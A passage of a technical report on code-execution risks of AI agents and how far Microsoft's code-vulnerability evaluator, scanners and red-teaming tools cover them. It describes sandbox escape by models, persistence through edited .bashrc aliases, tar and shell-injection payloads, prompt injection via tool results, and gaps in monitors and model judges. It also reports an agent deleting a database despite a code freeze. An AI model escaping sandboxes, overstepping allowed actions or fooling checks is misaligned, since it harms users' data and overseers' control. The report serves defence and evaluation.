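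A chain of tool calls can also end in code execution even if no single tool can run code. RedCode and DTap both include a scenario in which the agent adds an alias to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that a Linux shell runs when it starts. An alias can change what a familiar command does. The agent only edits a text file, but the altered command runs when the user next opens a terminal and types its name. By then the agent's session may have ended, along with any monitoring of it.

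### Escape from the sandbox

A sandbox limits all these harms only as long as the program can't escape it. A Docker container separates a program's files and processes from those of the host machine, but the container and the host share a kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let the program escape. A careless setting can too, such as one that lets the container change the host's files.

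In the Auto-GPT example, the attacker used an injection to run commands inside a container, then exploited an error in the container's configuration to reach the host. Snyk, a security company, distinguishes ASI05 from ordinary tool misuse by outcomes such as control of the host and changes that persist after the session.

An agent could also find a way out of its sandbox by itself. SandboxEscapeBench tests whether models can break out of containers with known weaknesses, including configuration mistakes, excessive privileges and kernel flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that capable frontier models can find and exploit these weaknesses. Because the researchers planted them, the result shows what a model can do in a faulty sandbox, but not how many real sandboxes are faulty or how often a model would try to escape without being told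 to.

The same survey describes SandboxEval, which tests the software that researchers use to run model-written code during safety evaluations. It checks for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. These checks matter for exploit tests like those in SusVibes, which have to run untrusted code.

### Exhausted machines and budgets

Code can do harm by using too many resources. An endless loop occupies a processor, and a program that keeps requesting memory can stop others on the same machine. Agents can also add model costs, because each failed run may prompt another call to the model. ReversingLabs quotes Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, who warns that one user request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations.

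Nested retries multiply quickly. Suppose the shop's agent attempts a task up to five times, each attempt runs a script up to five times, and each run contacts a payment service up to five times. If the service is down, one request from the manager leads the agent to contact it 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times. Each layer looks sensible alone, but the total could exceed the shop's quota with the service or add to the load that brought it down.

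Unbounded Consumption can occur without an attacker, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP rewrote its entry on this risk to focus on how a request that takes little effort to send can now trigger a very large amount of computation. The entry rose from tenth place in 2025 to sixth.

### What OWASP's ranking measures

OWASP's 2026 ranking of language-model risks gives three-quarters of the weight to a practitioner vote and one-quarter to incident data. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and automated classifiers sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The project's leaders wanted to keep one unusual year of data from overruling the practitioners, while still letting a large gap between the vote and the incident data change an entry's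 rank.

These weights strongly favour the vote. Suppose both sources scored each risk from 0 to 100. A risk with 100 from the vote and 0 from the incidents would get 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75. It would outrank a risk with 60 from the vote and 100 from the incidents, which would get 70. Prompt Injection is close to the first case. It ranks first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would miss the top ten on incidents alone.

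OWASP says the count is low because teams work hard on defence, which keeps successful attacks out of public databases. That is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because it would be low whether attacks were rare or well defended against. Classification may also lower the count. The official description of the Visual Studio flaw mentions only command injection, so a classifier relying on it would have no basis for counting the case as prompt injection.

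Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third. SC Media summarises it as the risk of giving an AI system more functionality, permissions or autonomy than it needs. In an announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the list, describes it as the risk where expert opinion most clearly matches the incident record. This makes its rise better supported than Prompt Injection's first place, but the ranking doesn't give the probability that a particular agent will cause harm. To estimate that probability, OWASP would need to know how many agents were in use, what they could do and how many incidents they caused.

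Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth, the largest fall on the list. This doesn't show that passing model output to `eval` has become safer, because an entry can fall when others become more urgent. Invicti reports that OWASP widened this entry to cover terminals and programs that fetch links automatically. The incident data is also uneven. A flaw in a product like Langflow gets a public record, but an agent that deletes a company's orders on a private server may leave no trace outside the company.

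## Which of these risks does the evaluator cover?

Microsoft's evaluator is best suited to checking the code inside an agent's tools and covers little of what the agent itself decides. Its 19 subclasses mostly describe ways a program mishandles data or exposes itself to attack, whereas the risks of running code depend more on which program the agent runs, on what data and with whose permission. The table compares the seven execution risks with the published definitions. "Partly covered" means that a definition addresses only part of the problem or could include it if read generously.

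| Risk | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions that lead to execution | None | None | Whether the agent obeys the instruction |
| Tools that execute the model's text | `eval` and `exec`, joined SQL, unchecked file paths and web addresses, unsafe unpacking of tar archives | Shell command injection, unsafe deserialisation | Missing permission checks, database accounts with too many rights |
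| Harmful commands run by mistake or on request | None | Damage from a coding bug | Valid commands on the wrong data, malicious software that a user requests |
| Malicious or invented packages | None | None | The choice and origin of a package |
| Chains of permitted tools | None | Sensitive data that a script writes to a file or log | The order of the calls and where the data goes |
| Escape from the sandbox | None | Files written outside the intended folder | Kernel flaws, container settings |
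| Resource exhaustion | None | Endless loops | Nested retries, model costs |

"Covered" means only that Microsoft names the flaw, since it has published no error rates for code. Coverage also depends on somebody submitting the source code of each tool to the judge.

### The checks closest to execution

Code injection is the most direct route, because the attacker's text runs immediately. Path injection and unsafe unpacking can lead to execution in two steps. Suppose the shop's agent unpacks a catalogue that a supplier has emailed:

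```python
tarfile.open("catalogue.tar").extractall("/srv/uploads")
```

On a version of Python that doesn't filter archive entries by default, an entry called `../../home/shop/.bashrc` is extracted outside the uploads folder and replaces the shell's start-up file. The supplier's commands then run when someone next opens a terminal. Server-side request forgery can also lead to code execution if the agent's machine can reach an internal service that accepts commands.

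### How far the broad definitions reach

Shell command injection is not on Microsoft's list. This line has the flaw:

```python
os.system("unzip " + filename)
```

A file called `a.zip; rm -r invoices` makes the shell run two commands, the second of which deletes the invoices. The closest subclass is `code-injection`, which Microsoft defines as running outside input as code, "such as eval or exec, enabling arbitrary command execution". The subclass may cover this case, since the definition mentions command execution, but it may also be limited to functions like the two examples, eval and exec.

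CodeQL treats code injection and shell command injection as separate flaws. GitHub's *Code injection* describes a check for user input that reaches `eval` or `exec` and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. GitHub's *Uncontrolled command line* describes the check for shell commands and rates it 9.8. Microsoft's subclass has the same name as the CodeQL check for code injection, so Microsoft may separate the two flaws in the same way. The evaluator would then leave out a flaw that GitHub rates as more severe than the one it includes. But even CodeQL doesn't separate them strictly, since its description of the shell check also mentions `exec` and `eval`. A model judge would probably flag an obvious `os.system` call anyway.

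Unsafe deserialisation is less likely to count as code injection, because a line such as `pickle.loads(saved)` doesn't visibly run anything. It too has a separate CodeQL check with a severity of 9.8. GitHub's *Deserialization of user-controlled data* warns that a lot of code may run while an object is being loaded, so inspecting the object afterwards is too late. A judge would need this information to connect the line with Microsoft's definition.

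The catch-all `likely-bugs` probably doesn't cover missing permission checks, even though forgetting one is a logic error. Microsoft's examples for this subclass are overflow and unchecked return values, which are visible in a few lines of code. To find a missing permission check, the judge needs information about who may see what, and the code often doesn't show that. In the Langflow case, the evaluator would have had grounds to fail the code for injection, but no subclass describes the missing login check that left the server open to strangers.

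The evaluator is even less able to detect malicious packages. Importing an invented package might count under `likely-bugs` because the import fails, but once an attacker publishes malware under that name, the import succeeds. The query and response don't show who published the package.

A developer can test which flaws the definitions cover in practice by submitting pairs of flawed and repaired samples. The judge covers a flaw if it rejects the flawed versions and accepts the repaired ones. Twenty pairs are enough to expose a large gap. If the judge caught none of 20 independent flawed samples, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its detection rate would be about 14 percent.

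### Three scripts and what they do

Suppose the shop's agent runs three scripts in one session. For a sales report, it uses a function that builds an SQL query from strings:

```python
def lookup(cursor, item):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE item = '" + item + "'")
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The evaluator should fail this function for SQL injection. But the agent calls it with "lamp" and "desk" and gets the right orders both times. The flaw does harm only if someone supplies an item name containing malicious SQL, and nobody outside the shop can do that in this session.

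Next, the manager asks the agent to delete the temporary copies in `/srv/invoices/tmp`, and the agent runs this:

```python
shutil.rmtree("/srv/invoices")
```

The call deletes the whole invoice folder, including the originals. The path is fixed text that no outsider can change, so this isn't path injection, and the line is valid Python. By default, the Python evaluator receives only the response, which doesn't show the judge which folder the manager meant. If the developer includes the request, the judge might detect the mismatch, but it could report the problem only by interpreting `likely-bugs` broadly.

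That subclass would cover a different program that causes the same loss. A C++ program might try to enter the temporary folder, ignore the return value that reports failure, and delete everything in the folder it is still in. Microsoft lists unchecked return values as an example of this subclass, so the judge has grounds to fail the C++ program. The Python script has no such bug, so it should pass.

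Last, the agent starts a small web server to test the order page:

```python
HTTPServer(("0.0.0.0", 8000), OrderPage).serve_forever()
```

The address `0.0.0.0` makes the server listen on all network interfaces, which is one of the 19 flaws. But the server runs in a sandbox where only programs already inside could connect to it, and the shop deletes the sandbox after the test.

| Script | Expected verdict | Harm in this session | Harm if the shop deploys it |
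|---|---|---|---|
| SQL query built from strings | Fail | None | Visitors can read other customers' orders |
| Deletion of the wrong folder | Pass | The shop loses its invoices | The same loss if the folder exists again |
| Server on all interfaces | Fail | Almost none | Outsiders may reach a test server |

These scripts would have a defect rate of 67 percent, but the only one that did any damage would be the one that passed. A flaw depends on what someone could make the code do, while the harm from running the code also depends on the data it receives, the permissions it has and what it can reach.

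### When the verdict arrives

A batch evaluation judges responses that already exist. This is early enough for code waiting for release, because the developer can repair `lookup` before it goes on the website. It is too late to prevent the deletion, because the invoices are gone before the judge receives the script. Microsoft says that its safety evaluations don't automate any actions, and that a person should review the results before deciding whether to deploy the application.

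Evaluating live traffic doesn't solve this problem. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) announced a preview feature that evaluates selected records of production runs. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a similar service in which the developer sets the percentage to sample. Both examine actions the agent has already taken. A random 10 percent sample has only a 10 percent chance of including a bad deletion that happens in one run. If the same fault occurred in ten runs, the chance of including at least one would be 65 percent, so sampling is better at finding repeated faults than rare accidents.

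A runtime guard is meant to stop a script before it runs. Foundry's guardrails, which are still in preview for agents, can scan a proposed tool call and block it, but code vulnerability is not among the 12 risks Microsoft lists as detectable by guardrails. If a developer answers in the set-up questionnaire that the agent generates, modifies or executes code, Microsoft enables "code safety controls" without defining them. These could include a vulnerability check, but a developer should test that before relying on it.

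A guardrail's timing also matters. OpenAI offers blocking guardrails, for cases where it is too risky to start the agent before the check finishes, and parallel ones, which reduce delay. A parallel check might not flag a fast script until it has finished running.

A developer could have the code evaluator check each script before the agent runs it. Of the three scripts above, this would block the harmless report and the harmless test but allow the one that deletes the invoices.

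### Evaluators that judge actions

Two Foundry evaluators come closer to covering the deletion problem. `builtin.prohibited_actions` checks whether an agent broke a policy on what it may do, and `builtin.sensitive_data_leakage` checks whether it revealed private data. Both take the query, the response and the tool calls, and return a pass or a fail. They were still in preview in June 2026, although Microsoft had announced the general release of Foundry's evaluations that spring. Microsoft provides previews without a service-level agreement and doesn't recommend them for production.

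Microsoft says the two evaluators work only with a live agent, not with a dataset, which would prevent a team from using them on old transcripts. But one of Microsoft's configuration examples takes the tool calls from a dataset, so a team may need to test whether that works.

The prohibited-actions evaluator needs a policy. As Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* explains, Foundry drafts a list of prohibited actions for the agent, and a person reviews and edits it. The red-teaming tool then uses the approved list to write its attacks and to judge the results. Microsoft's template treats three kinds of action differently:

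- The agent may never take some actions, such as social scoring.
- It needs a person's approval for high-risk actions, such as financial transactions.
- Before an irreversible action, such as deleting files, it must disclose what it will do and get confirmation.

The invoice deletion should fail under this template because the agent didn't ask for confirmation, but deleting the right folder without asking would also fail. If the agent had asked to delete the temporary copies, received a yes and then deleted the whole folder, the evaluator would have to compare the confirmed action with the path the agent deleted to find the violation. The evaluator measures compliance with a policy, which is a better guide to harm than the presence of a code flaw, but still an imperfect one.

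The policy also limits the test, because the tool has no basis for provoking an action the policy doesn't list, or for counting it as a violation. Bhatt and colleagues' benchmark had a similar weakness.

Microsoft says the prohibited-actions test focuses on the tool level. This suits tools with narrow jobs, such as issuing refunds, but is less suitable for a code interpreter, because a calculation and a deletion are both calls to the same tool. The evaluator has to read the script in the arguments to tell them apart. The red-teaming tool also doesn't support agents hosted outside Foundry, browser automation or tools that control a computer's screen and keyboard.

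The leakage evaluator searches the agent's output for sensitive data in recognisable formats, whether the data is real or made up. Microsoft (2025) describes tests that fill simulated databases and password stores with invented sensitive data. Some attacks ask for a bank account number directly, while others ask for "sample" numbers under the pretext of compliance work.

This method should work well for card numbers but less well for much of the shop's other data. If a visitor tricks the agent into listing other customers' orders, the output may look just like a legitimate reply to Maria, because the format doesn't show who is entitled to the data. The pattern matching might also miss data that is encoded before it is sent out. The evaluator counts made-up data too, so an invented account number can cause a failure even though nobody's information leaked.

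Microsoft describes both tests as single-turn and English-only, but its cloud example sets the number of turns to five. A team that needs to test longer attacks should inspect the conversations in the results. The simulated tools can return invented data but can't imitate the effects of an action, and Microsoft limits the attacks because it lacks a completely locked-down sandbox. A passing result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a deletion went ahead in the shop's real systems.

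The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found related gaps in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework behind the red-teaming tool. It says PyRIT can automate attacks over several turns but is weak at tracking an agent's state and analysing its behaviour over long periods. These gaps matter when harm builds up over many steps, such as when an agent chains permitted tools together.

The action evaluators cover prompt injection, which the code evaluator misses completely. The red-teaming tool can hide instructions in emails or documents that simulated tools return. It then measures whether the agent leaks data, takes a prohibited action or departs from its task. The result does not depend on how well the agent writes code.

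Another Microsoft feature, Task Adherence, can run a similar check before the agent acts. It compares a planned tool call with the conversation and returns a warning that the developer's software can use to block the call. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks to see recent calendar events and the agent plans to call `clear_calendar_events()`. The mistake is obvious from the tool's name, as it is in Microsoft's other examples of misaligned calls. The invoice deletion is harder to catch because the manager did ask for a deletion and only the path is wrong. Task Adherence also offers little protection against a user who deliberately requests harm, since the harmful call can match the request.

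### Flaws that outlast the session

The code evaluator is most useful when the agent's code stays in use. Suppose the agent saves `lookup` in the code behind the shop's search page. It writes a file and runs the functional tests, both of which the shop permits, and it reveals no private data. The two action evaluators should pass the session, and Task Adherence should pass it too because the manager asked for a search function.

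The flaw then stays on the website until somebody fixes the code. If the page gets 1,000 visitors a day and one in 100,000 tries an SQL injection, the shop can expect an attempt about every 100 days. An action check on the original session can't detect this harm, because the attack hasn't happened yet.

The code evaluator can find the flaw before release, and one repair then protects every later visitor. The test server also becomes a concern if the agent copies its code from the sandbox to the live website. The shop should therefore prioritize files that the agent leaves in the code base or adds to its own tools.

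## When is the evaluator unavailable, and what can replace its measurement?

The online shop needs a Foundry project in one of six regions to use Microsoft's evaluator on the files its agent leaves behind. Foundry's batch evaluation, which runs evaluators over a set of responses, is available in 33 regions. A team outside the six regions, or one that writes PHP or works on a sealed network, needs another way to measure how often its agent writes flawed code. Scanners, model judges and exploit tests can find flaws, but the team also needs a random sample that people have checked to turn their verdicts into a credible rate.

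### Where the evaluator doesn't run

In June 2026, Microsoft listed these regions for the two services:

| Area | Code-vulnerability evaluator | Batch evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | East US 2, North Central US | Brazil South, Canada Central, Canada East, Central US, East US, East US 2, North Central US, South Central US, West Central US, West US, West US 2, West US 3 |
| Europe | France Central, Sweden Central, Switzerland West | France Central, Germany West Central, Italy North, North Europe, Norway East, Poland Central, Spain Central, Sweden Central, Switzerland North, UK South, West Europe |
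| Asia Pacific | Australia East | Australia East, Central India, East Asia, Japan East, Japan West, Korea Central, South India, Southeast Asia |
| Middle East and Africa | None | South Africa North, UAE North |

Switzerland West is an odd entry because Microsoft doesn't list it for batch evaluation. It was also missing from Microsoft's May 2026 list of regions where customers could create a Foundry project. A Swiss company should run a trial evaluation in that region before relying on it.

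US government agencies and their partners can use Azure Government, a separate version of Microsoft's cloud with regions in Arizona and Virginia. Neither region is in the table. Microsoft also lists Azure OpenAI Evaluation, Azure AI Agents and batch jobs as unsupported there, but doesn't mention the safety evaluators by name. An agency should ask Microsoft whether they are available, but it would be sensible to plan without them.

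A data-residency rule, which limits the countries where a company may store or process data, can prevent a company from using the evaluator even if it has a Foundry project. A company whose code must stay in the European Union can use France Central or Sweden Central. If the code must stay in Germany, the United Kingdom or Japan, the company can run batch evaluations but not this evaluator. The developer doesn't choose a deployment for Microsoft's hosted judge, so a company with a strict rule should get written confirmation of where the judge processes the code. If the developer has connected Application Insights, Azure's monitoring service, the company should check that too, because Foundry sends evaluation data to it.

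Network isolation is a smaller obstacle if the company can still use Azure. Microsoft lets customers run evaluations inside their own virtual network, a private section of its cloud, in 27 regions, including all the code evaluator's regions except Switzerland West. In May, Microsoft (2026) also announced the general release of a network it manages for the customer. But the judge runs on Microsoft's servers, so a company can't use it from a network with no connection to Azure.

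### Missing measurements that look like passes

In an unsupported region, the developer knows that there is no result. Other gaps are harder to notice, because the evaluator may return a pass without checking code that is written in an unsupported language or that appears in an earlier turn of the conversation or in a tool call.

Submitting each piece of code separately lets the evaluator check code from earlier turns and tool calls. It doesn't help with unsupported languages such as PHP, because Microsoft doesn't allow plug-ins or extensions to its safety evaluations. A team that writes PHP therefore needs a substitute in every region.

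Service limits usually cause only a delay. A batch can contain 100,000 rows of up to 2 MB each, so 250,000 scripts need three runs. One script will rarely reach 2 MB, although a complete agent log might. Microsoft also limits how often a customer can start runs, but a refused request comes with a waiting time, after which the developer's software can try again. Runs can also fail because of the project's set-up. To prevent this, Microsoft advises assigning the "Foundry User" role to the project's managed identity, the account under which the project runs.

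### What counts as a replacement

Security standards call a substitute measure a compensating control. In SP 800-53, the American standards agency NIST defines compensating controls as controls that an organisation uses in place of its baseline controls and that provide equivalent or comparable protection. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that handle card payments, sets more conditions. The business must have a legitimate, documented reason why it can't meet the original requirement. The substitute must meet that requirement's intent and rigour, provide a similar level of defence and go beyond what the standard already requires. The business must also record how it tested the substitute and how it will maintain it.

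Neither standard requires Microsoft's evaluator, so they apply only by analogy, but they still give a useful test for a replacement. It should address the same risk with comparable strength, and the team should have evidence that it works.

For this evaluator, addressing the same risk means measuring how often the agent's code contains the listed flaws. A sandbox doesn't measure how many scripts contain SQL injection flaws, and it offers no protection once the shop copies a vulnerable script to its website. Limiting the damage a flaw can do may be a good reason to worry less about it, but it doesn't replace measuring how often flaws occur.

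Under the PCI DSS condition about going beyond existing demands, a shop that already requires a colleague to read every change before release can't count that reading as the replacement. It could instead have the colleague label a random sample against the 19 definitions and record the results, which would produce a measurement that the ordinary review doesn't.

Without published error rates for Microsoft's evaluator, it is difficult to show that the substitute is comparably strong. The shop can measure the substitute's errors against expert labels. If the shop's rules cover only company data, it can also run public test code through both the substitute and the hosted evaluator, using a project in a supported region. This would show where the two disagree without sending the shop's own code abroad.

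### Comparing the substitutes

All the substitutes in the table can run on a company's own machines. The openly available scanner built for model output is the Insecure Code Detector from Bhatt and colleagues' benchmark. The Semgrep version listed is the free Community Edition.

| Substitute | Languages | Incomplete snippets | Cost and licence | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | C, C++, C#, Go, Java, Kotlin, JavaScript, TypeScript, Python, Ruby and Swift, among others | Often too little context to trace the data | Free for open-source code and academic research; private code needs a paid licence | Flaws with no known source, sink or pattern |
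| Semgrep | About 30, with many more rules for some than others | Usually | Free; open-source engine (LGPL 2.1), but Semgrep's own rules are for internal use only | Flaws spread over several functions or files |
| Bandit | Python | Only if the syntax is valid | Free; open source (Apache 2.0) | Where the data comes from |
| Insecure Code Detector | C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Rust | Yes, but with many misses | Free; open source (MIT) | Variants that its patterns don't match |
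| Self-hosted model judge | Any that the model knows well | Yes | Hardware and set-up; terms depend on the model | Inconsistent verdicts, with unknown error rates until someone measures them |
| Exploit tests | Any that the team can run | No | Mostly staff time | Attacks that nobody wrote |
| Expert review | Any that the reviewers know | Yes, with guesses about the missing code | Highest cost per item | Flaws that depend on distant code; disagreement over vague definitions |

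CodeQL is a natural choice for a complete project, but a company generally has to pay for a licence to scan its own private code, even if a model wrote that code. GitHub charges by the number of people who contribute to the code. CodeQL also does not check SQL files, although it can find SQL injection in Python or Java code that builds a query.

Semgrep is easier to use on fragments because it can match patterns in a file without building the whole program. However, its free version doesn't trace data between files, which matters for some of the 19 subclasses. For example, one rule finds browser redirects to an address that a user controls. The rule is set to use cross-file analysis, a commercial feature, so the free version can run it but may miss a redirect whose address comes from another file.

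Bandit is quick and simple, and its checks include shell commands and unsafe deserialisation, which Microsoft's definitions don't clearly cover. But it doesn't trace data, so it warns about Python's `random` module whether the shop uses the module for a password-reset link or to choose a product for the home page. It also skips files with syntax errors. A team that counts only warnings would record those files as clean, so the team should count skipped files separately.

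A self-hosted judge can suit a sealed network. VC-Judge, the small judge that Mou and colleagues trained, has 8 billion parameters, which take up about 16 GB of memory at two bytes each and fit on a single large graphics card. A judge can also read shell script, for which scanners tend to have few security rules. The team should keep the same model, prompt and settings throughout, which is easier than with a hosted judge because nobody else can change the model.

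Exploit tests and expert review are too slow to use on every script in a large set, so they are best used to check a sample. Exploit tests can also settle disagreements about individual flaws. If two reviewers disagree over whether a visitor can reach the joined SQL in `find_orders`, attacking a running copy may settle this. A failed attack proves less than a successful one, because another attack could still work.

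### CodeQL's queries and the 19 subclasses

CodeQL also deserves attention because 18 of Microsoft's 19 subclass names match identifiers of CodeQL queries, the individual checks it runs. GitHub's *CWE coverage for Python* lists 15 of the names, each with the prefix `py/`. The other three, reflected cross-site scripting and the two redirect flaws, appear among the JavaScript queries. GitHub lists the first in *CodeQL full CWE coverage* and describes the redirect flaws in *Server-side URL redirect* and *Client-side URL redirect*.

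The table gives the specific CWE numbers for each query and leaves out the broader parent categories that GitHub also lists.

| Microsoft's subclass | Same name in CodeQL | CWE numbers | Difference or gap in CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sql-injection` | Python | 89 | Separate Python query for NoSQL |
| `code-injection` | Python | 94, 95, 116 | No query of this name for Java, Go or C++ |
| `path-injection` | Python | 22, 23, 36, 73, 99 | None found |
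| `tarslip` | Python | 22 | Separate query for zip archives |
| `reflected-xss` | JavaScript | 79, 116 | Called `reflective-xss` in Python |
| `full-ssrf` | Python | 918 | Separate query for partly controlled addresses |
| `server-side-unvalidated-url-redirection` | JavaScript | 601 | Called `url-redirection` in Python |
| `client-side-unvalidated-url-redirection` | JavaScript | 79, 116, 601 | None found |
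| `incomplete-url-substring-sanitization` | Python | 20 | No query of this name for Java, C#, Go or C++ |
| `incomplete-hostname-regexp` | Python | 20 | No query of this name for Java, C# or C++ |
| `hardcoded-credentials` | Python | 259, 321, 798 | Separate query for Flask's secret key |
| `clear-text-logging-sensitive-data` | Python | 312, 359, 532 | None found |
| `clear-text-storage-sensitive-data` | Python | 312, 315, 359 | None found |
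| `stack-trace-exposure` | Python | 209, 497 | None found |
| `weak-cryptographic-algorithm` | Python | 327 | Separate query for weak hashing of sensitive data, such as passwords |
| `insecure-randomness` | Python | 338 | Separate query for predictable tokens |
| `flask-debug` | Python | 215, 489 | None found |
| `bind-socket-all-network-interfaces` | Python | 200 | None found |
| `likely-bugs` | None | No single number | Many separate queries |

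Names as unusual as `bind-socket-all-network-interfaces` are unlikely to match by chance. Microsoft owns GitHub and says its safety evaluators draw on earlier projects such as GitHub Copilot. But its description of the evaluator doesn't mention CodeQL or explain the names, so a common origin is only a reasonable guess. Even if the guess is right, a model judge that uses a definition based on a query will not give the same results as the query.

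The exception, `likely-bugs`, seems to be the name of a family of checks. A CodeQL configuration file from QEMU, an open-source program that emulates computers, includes a C++ query whose identifier begins with `cpp/likely-bugs/`. CodeQL has a Python query tagged CWE-252 for unchecked return values, one of Microsoft's two examples. The other example is overflow. GitHub's *Bad check for overflow of integer addition* describes a C++ query tagged CWE-190 and CWE-192, but that query finds faulty overflow checks. The shop's price calculation has no overflow check, so the query wouldn't flag it.

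A team that uses CodeQL as a replacement has to choose its queries carefully. Enabling only the 15 Python queries with matching names would leave out Python's checks for redirects and reflected cross-site scripting, which have other names. A query in GitHub's list may also be missing from an installation. GitHub divides its built-in queries into a default set and an extended set, and it warns that the first release of Enterprise Server 3.15, a version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines, may lack some of them. A company on a sealed network might not update for a long time, so it should test each query on a small file that contains the flaw it should detect.

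CodeQL also checks for flaws outside Microsoft's list. These include template injection, the fault that let a model's reply run a command through Jinja2, and prompt injection, which CodeQL checks for with a Python query. The extra checks are worth running, but the shop should count their findings separately. Otherwise its defect rate could rise only because it looked for more kinds of flaw.

### From code to a corrected rate

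The first step is to collect the code from both responses and tool calls. The shop should decide what counts as one item, such as one script or one changed file, and use that definition throughout. It should remove exact duplicates, or at least record them, because an agent that runs the same script 50 times hasn't provided 50 independent examples. It should leave replies without code out of the total. It should also keep a separate count of code that the detectors can't read, because that code hasn't passed any check.

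The shop then runs two different kinds of detector on every item and counts the item as flagged if either one flags it. Semgrep and Bandit are a poor pair for Python, as their overlap in *SecDrift* suggests. A scanner and a judge are more promising because they tend to make different mistakes, as the Insecure Code Detector and GPT-4o did in Mou and colleagues' test. The shop can run its own detectors inside Foundry as custom code evaluators, but Microsoft said in May 2026 that six of the batch regions didn't support these: Canada East, Central India, East Asia, East US, North Europe and South India. Shops there can run the detectors on their own servers.

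Next, experts label a random sample of the flagged items and another of the passed items. They should see the two samples mixed, without the detectors' verdicts, so that a warning doesn't influence them. Two people should label each item independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The labels need written definitions, because reviewers tend to agree more closely on whether code has a named flaw than on whether it is secure in general.

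In a hypothetical month, the shop's agent writes 2,000 scripts. At least one detector flags 400 of them, and both pass the other 1,600. The experts label 100 of the flagged scripts and 200 of the passed ones.

| Detectors' verdict | Scripts | Labelled sample | Flawed in sample | Estimated flawed scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 240 |
| Passed | 1,600 | 200 | 8 (4%) | 64 |
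| Total | 2,000 | 300 | 68 | 304 |

The estimated defect rate is 304 of 2,000, or 15.2 percent. The detectors flagged 20 percent, which is too high because of false alarms. If the experts had labelled only flagged scripts, the shop would have estimated 12 percent and missed the 64 flawed scripts that passed. Dividing the 68 flawed scripts in the combined sample by 300 would give 23 percent, which is also too high, because the experts labelled a much larger share of the flagged scripts than of the passed ones.

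The uncertainty depends on both samples. Write *W* for each group's share of all the scripts, *q* for the flawed share of its sample and *n* for the sample's size. The standard error of the overall rate is then approximately:

SE = √[*W*₁²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂²*q*₂(1 − *q*₂)/*n*₂]

For the flagged group, *W* is 0.2, *q* is 0.60 and *n* is 100. For the passed group, they are 0.8, 0.04 and 200. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 3 points, so the shop can report a defect rate of 15 percent, with a range of roughly 12 to 18 percent.

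The same labels give the detectors' error rates. Together, the detectors have a precision of 60 percent and a recall of 79 percent (240 of 304), and they flag 9 percent of the safe scripts (160 of 1,696). The recall figure is quite uncertain because it is estimated from only eight missed flaws. The 95 percent range for the flawed share of passed scripts is about 1.7 to 7.7 percent. If 240 of the flagged scripts are flawed, as estimated, that range puts recall between about 66 and 90 percent.

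The next month, the shop can put these error rates and the new share of flagged scripts into the correction formula without labelling another full sample. This is reasonable only while the detectors, the agent and its tasks stay much the same. A new model may write different flaws, so the shop should label a new sample when it changes models.

If labelling takes each reviewer ten minutes per script, two reviewers need 100 hours to label 300 scripts, not counting the time to settle disagreements. A smaller sample takes less time but gives a wider range. In this example, extra labels would be most useful in the passed sample, which contributes more to the uncertainty than the flagged one.

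### When the sample contains no flaws

A shop with a better agent might label 100 randomly chosen passes and find nothing wrong. This doesn't show that all the passes are safe. If a share *p* of them were flawed, the chance of finding no flaw in 100 independent draws would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

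The flawed share could therefore still be as high as about 3 percent, or about 47 of 1,600 passed scripts. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 clean labels, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers catch every flaw. If they catch only 80 percent, the limit rises from 3 to 3.7 percent. The calculation also assumes that the scripts are independent. If all 100 came from a few sessions in which the agent reused the same code, the limit could be much higher. The shop should sample from many sessions and report the number of sessions, the rate and its range, and the code it couldn't check.

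## Which controls limit the harm when unchecked code runs?

A team that can't check every script can still limit what a bad one can reach. If the online shop's agent works on a copy of the orders and has no network access, a wrong deletion takes a few minutes to fix, and an injected instruction can't make a script send the customer list to an outsider. The operating system and the network enforce these limits whatever the model does. An instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it, and Replit's agent deleted a database despite the code freeze. In OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list, Michael Bargury of Zenity also advises companies to contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts.

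### OWASP's mitigations for unexpected code execution

OWASP has seven guidelines for ASI05, its entry on unexpected code execution. In *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents*, Velida applies them to Biotrackr, a small chatbot for personal health data. The table summarizes the guidelines and adds what enforces each one.

| OWASP's guideline | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Validate and encode the model's output before using it | Ordinary software around the model |
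| Keep agents away from production systems, and run security evaluations and hostile unit tests before release | Access rules and the release process |
| Ban `eval` in production, and use safe interpreters and taint tracking | The application's code and a scanner |
| Run code in sandboxed containers, never as root (the administrator account), with limits on network access, files and packages | The operating system, the network and the package installer |
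| Separate sessions, grant the least privilege, refuse when something fails, and put a check between writing code and running it | Permissions and system design, though the check may itself be a model |
| Require human approval for runs with extra privileges, and keep the list of automatic runs under version control | Software that holds the run, and the approver's judgement |
| Use static analysis and runtime monitoring | Scanners, logs and whoever responds to an alarm |

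None of the seven controls relies on the agent's model behaving well. But a team can reintroduce that dependence, for example by using a model judge as the check before a run. An attacker who can influence the code may then also be able to influence the judge, perhaps with a comment in the script.

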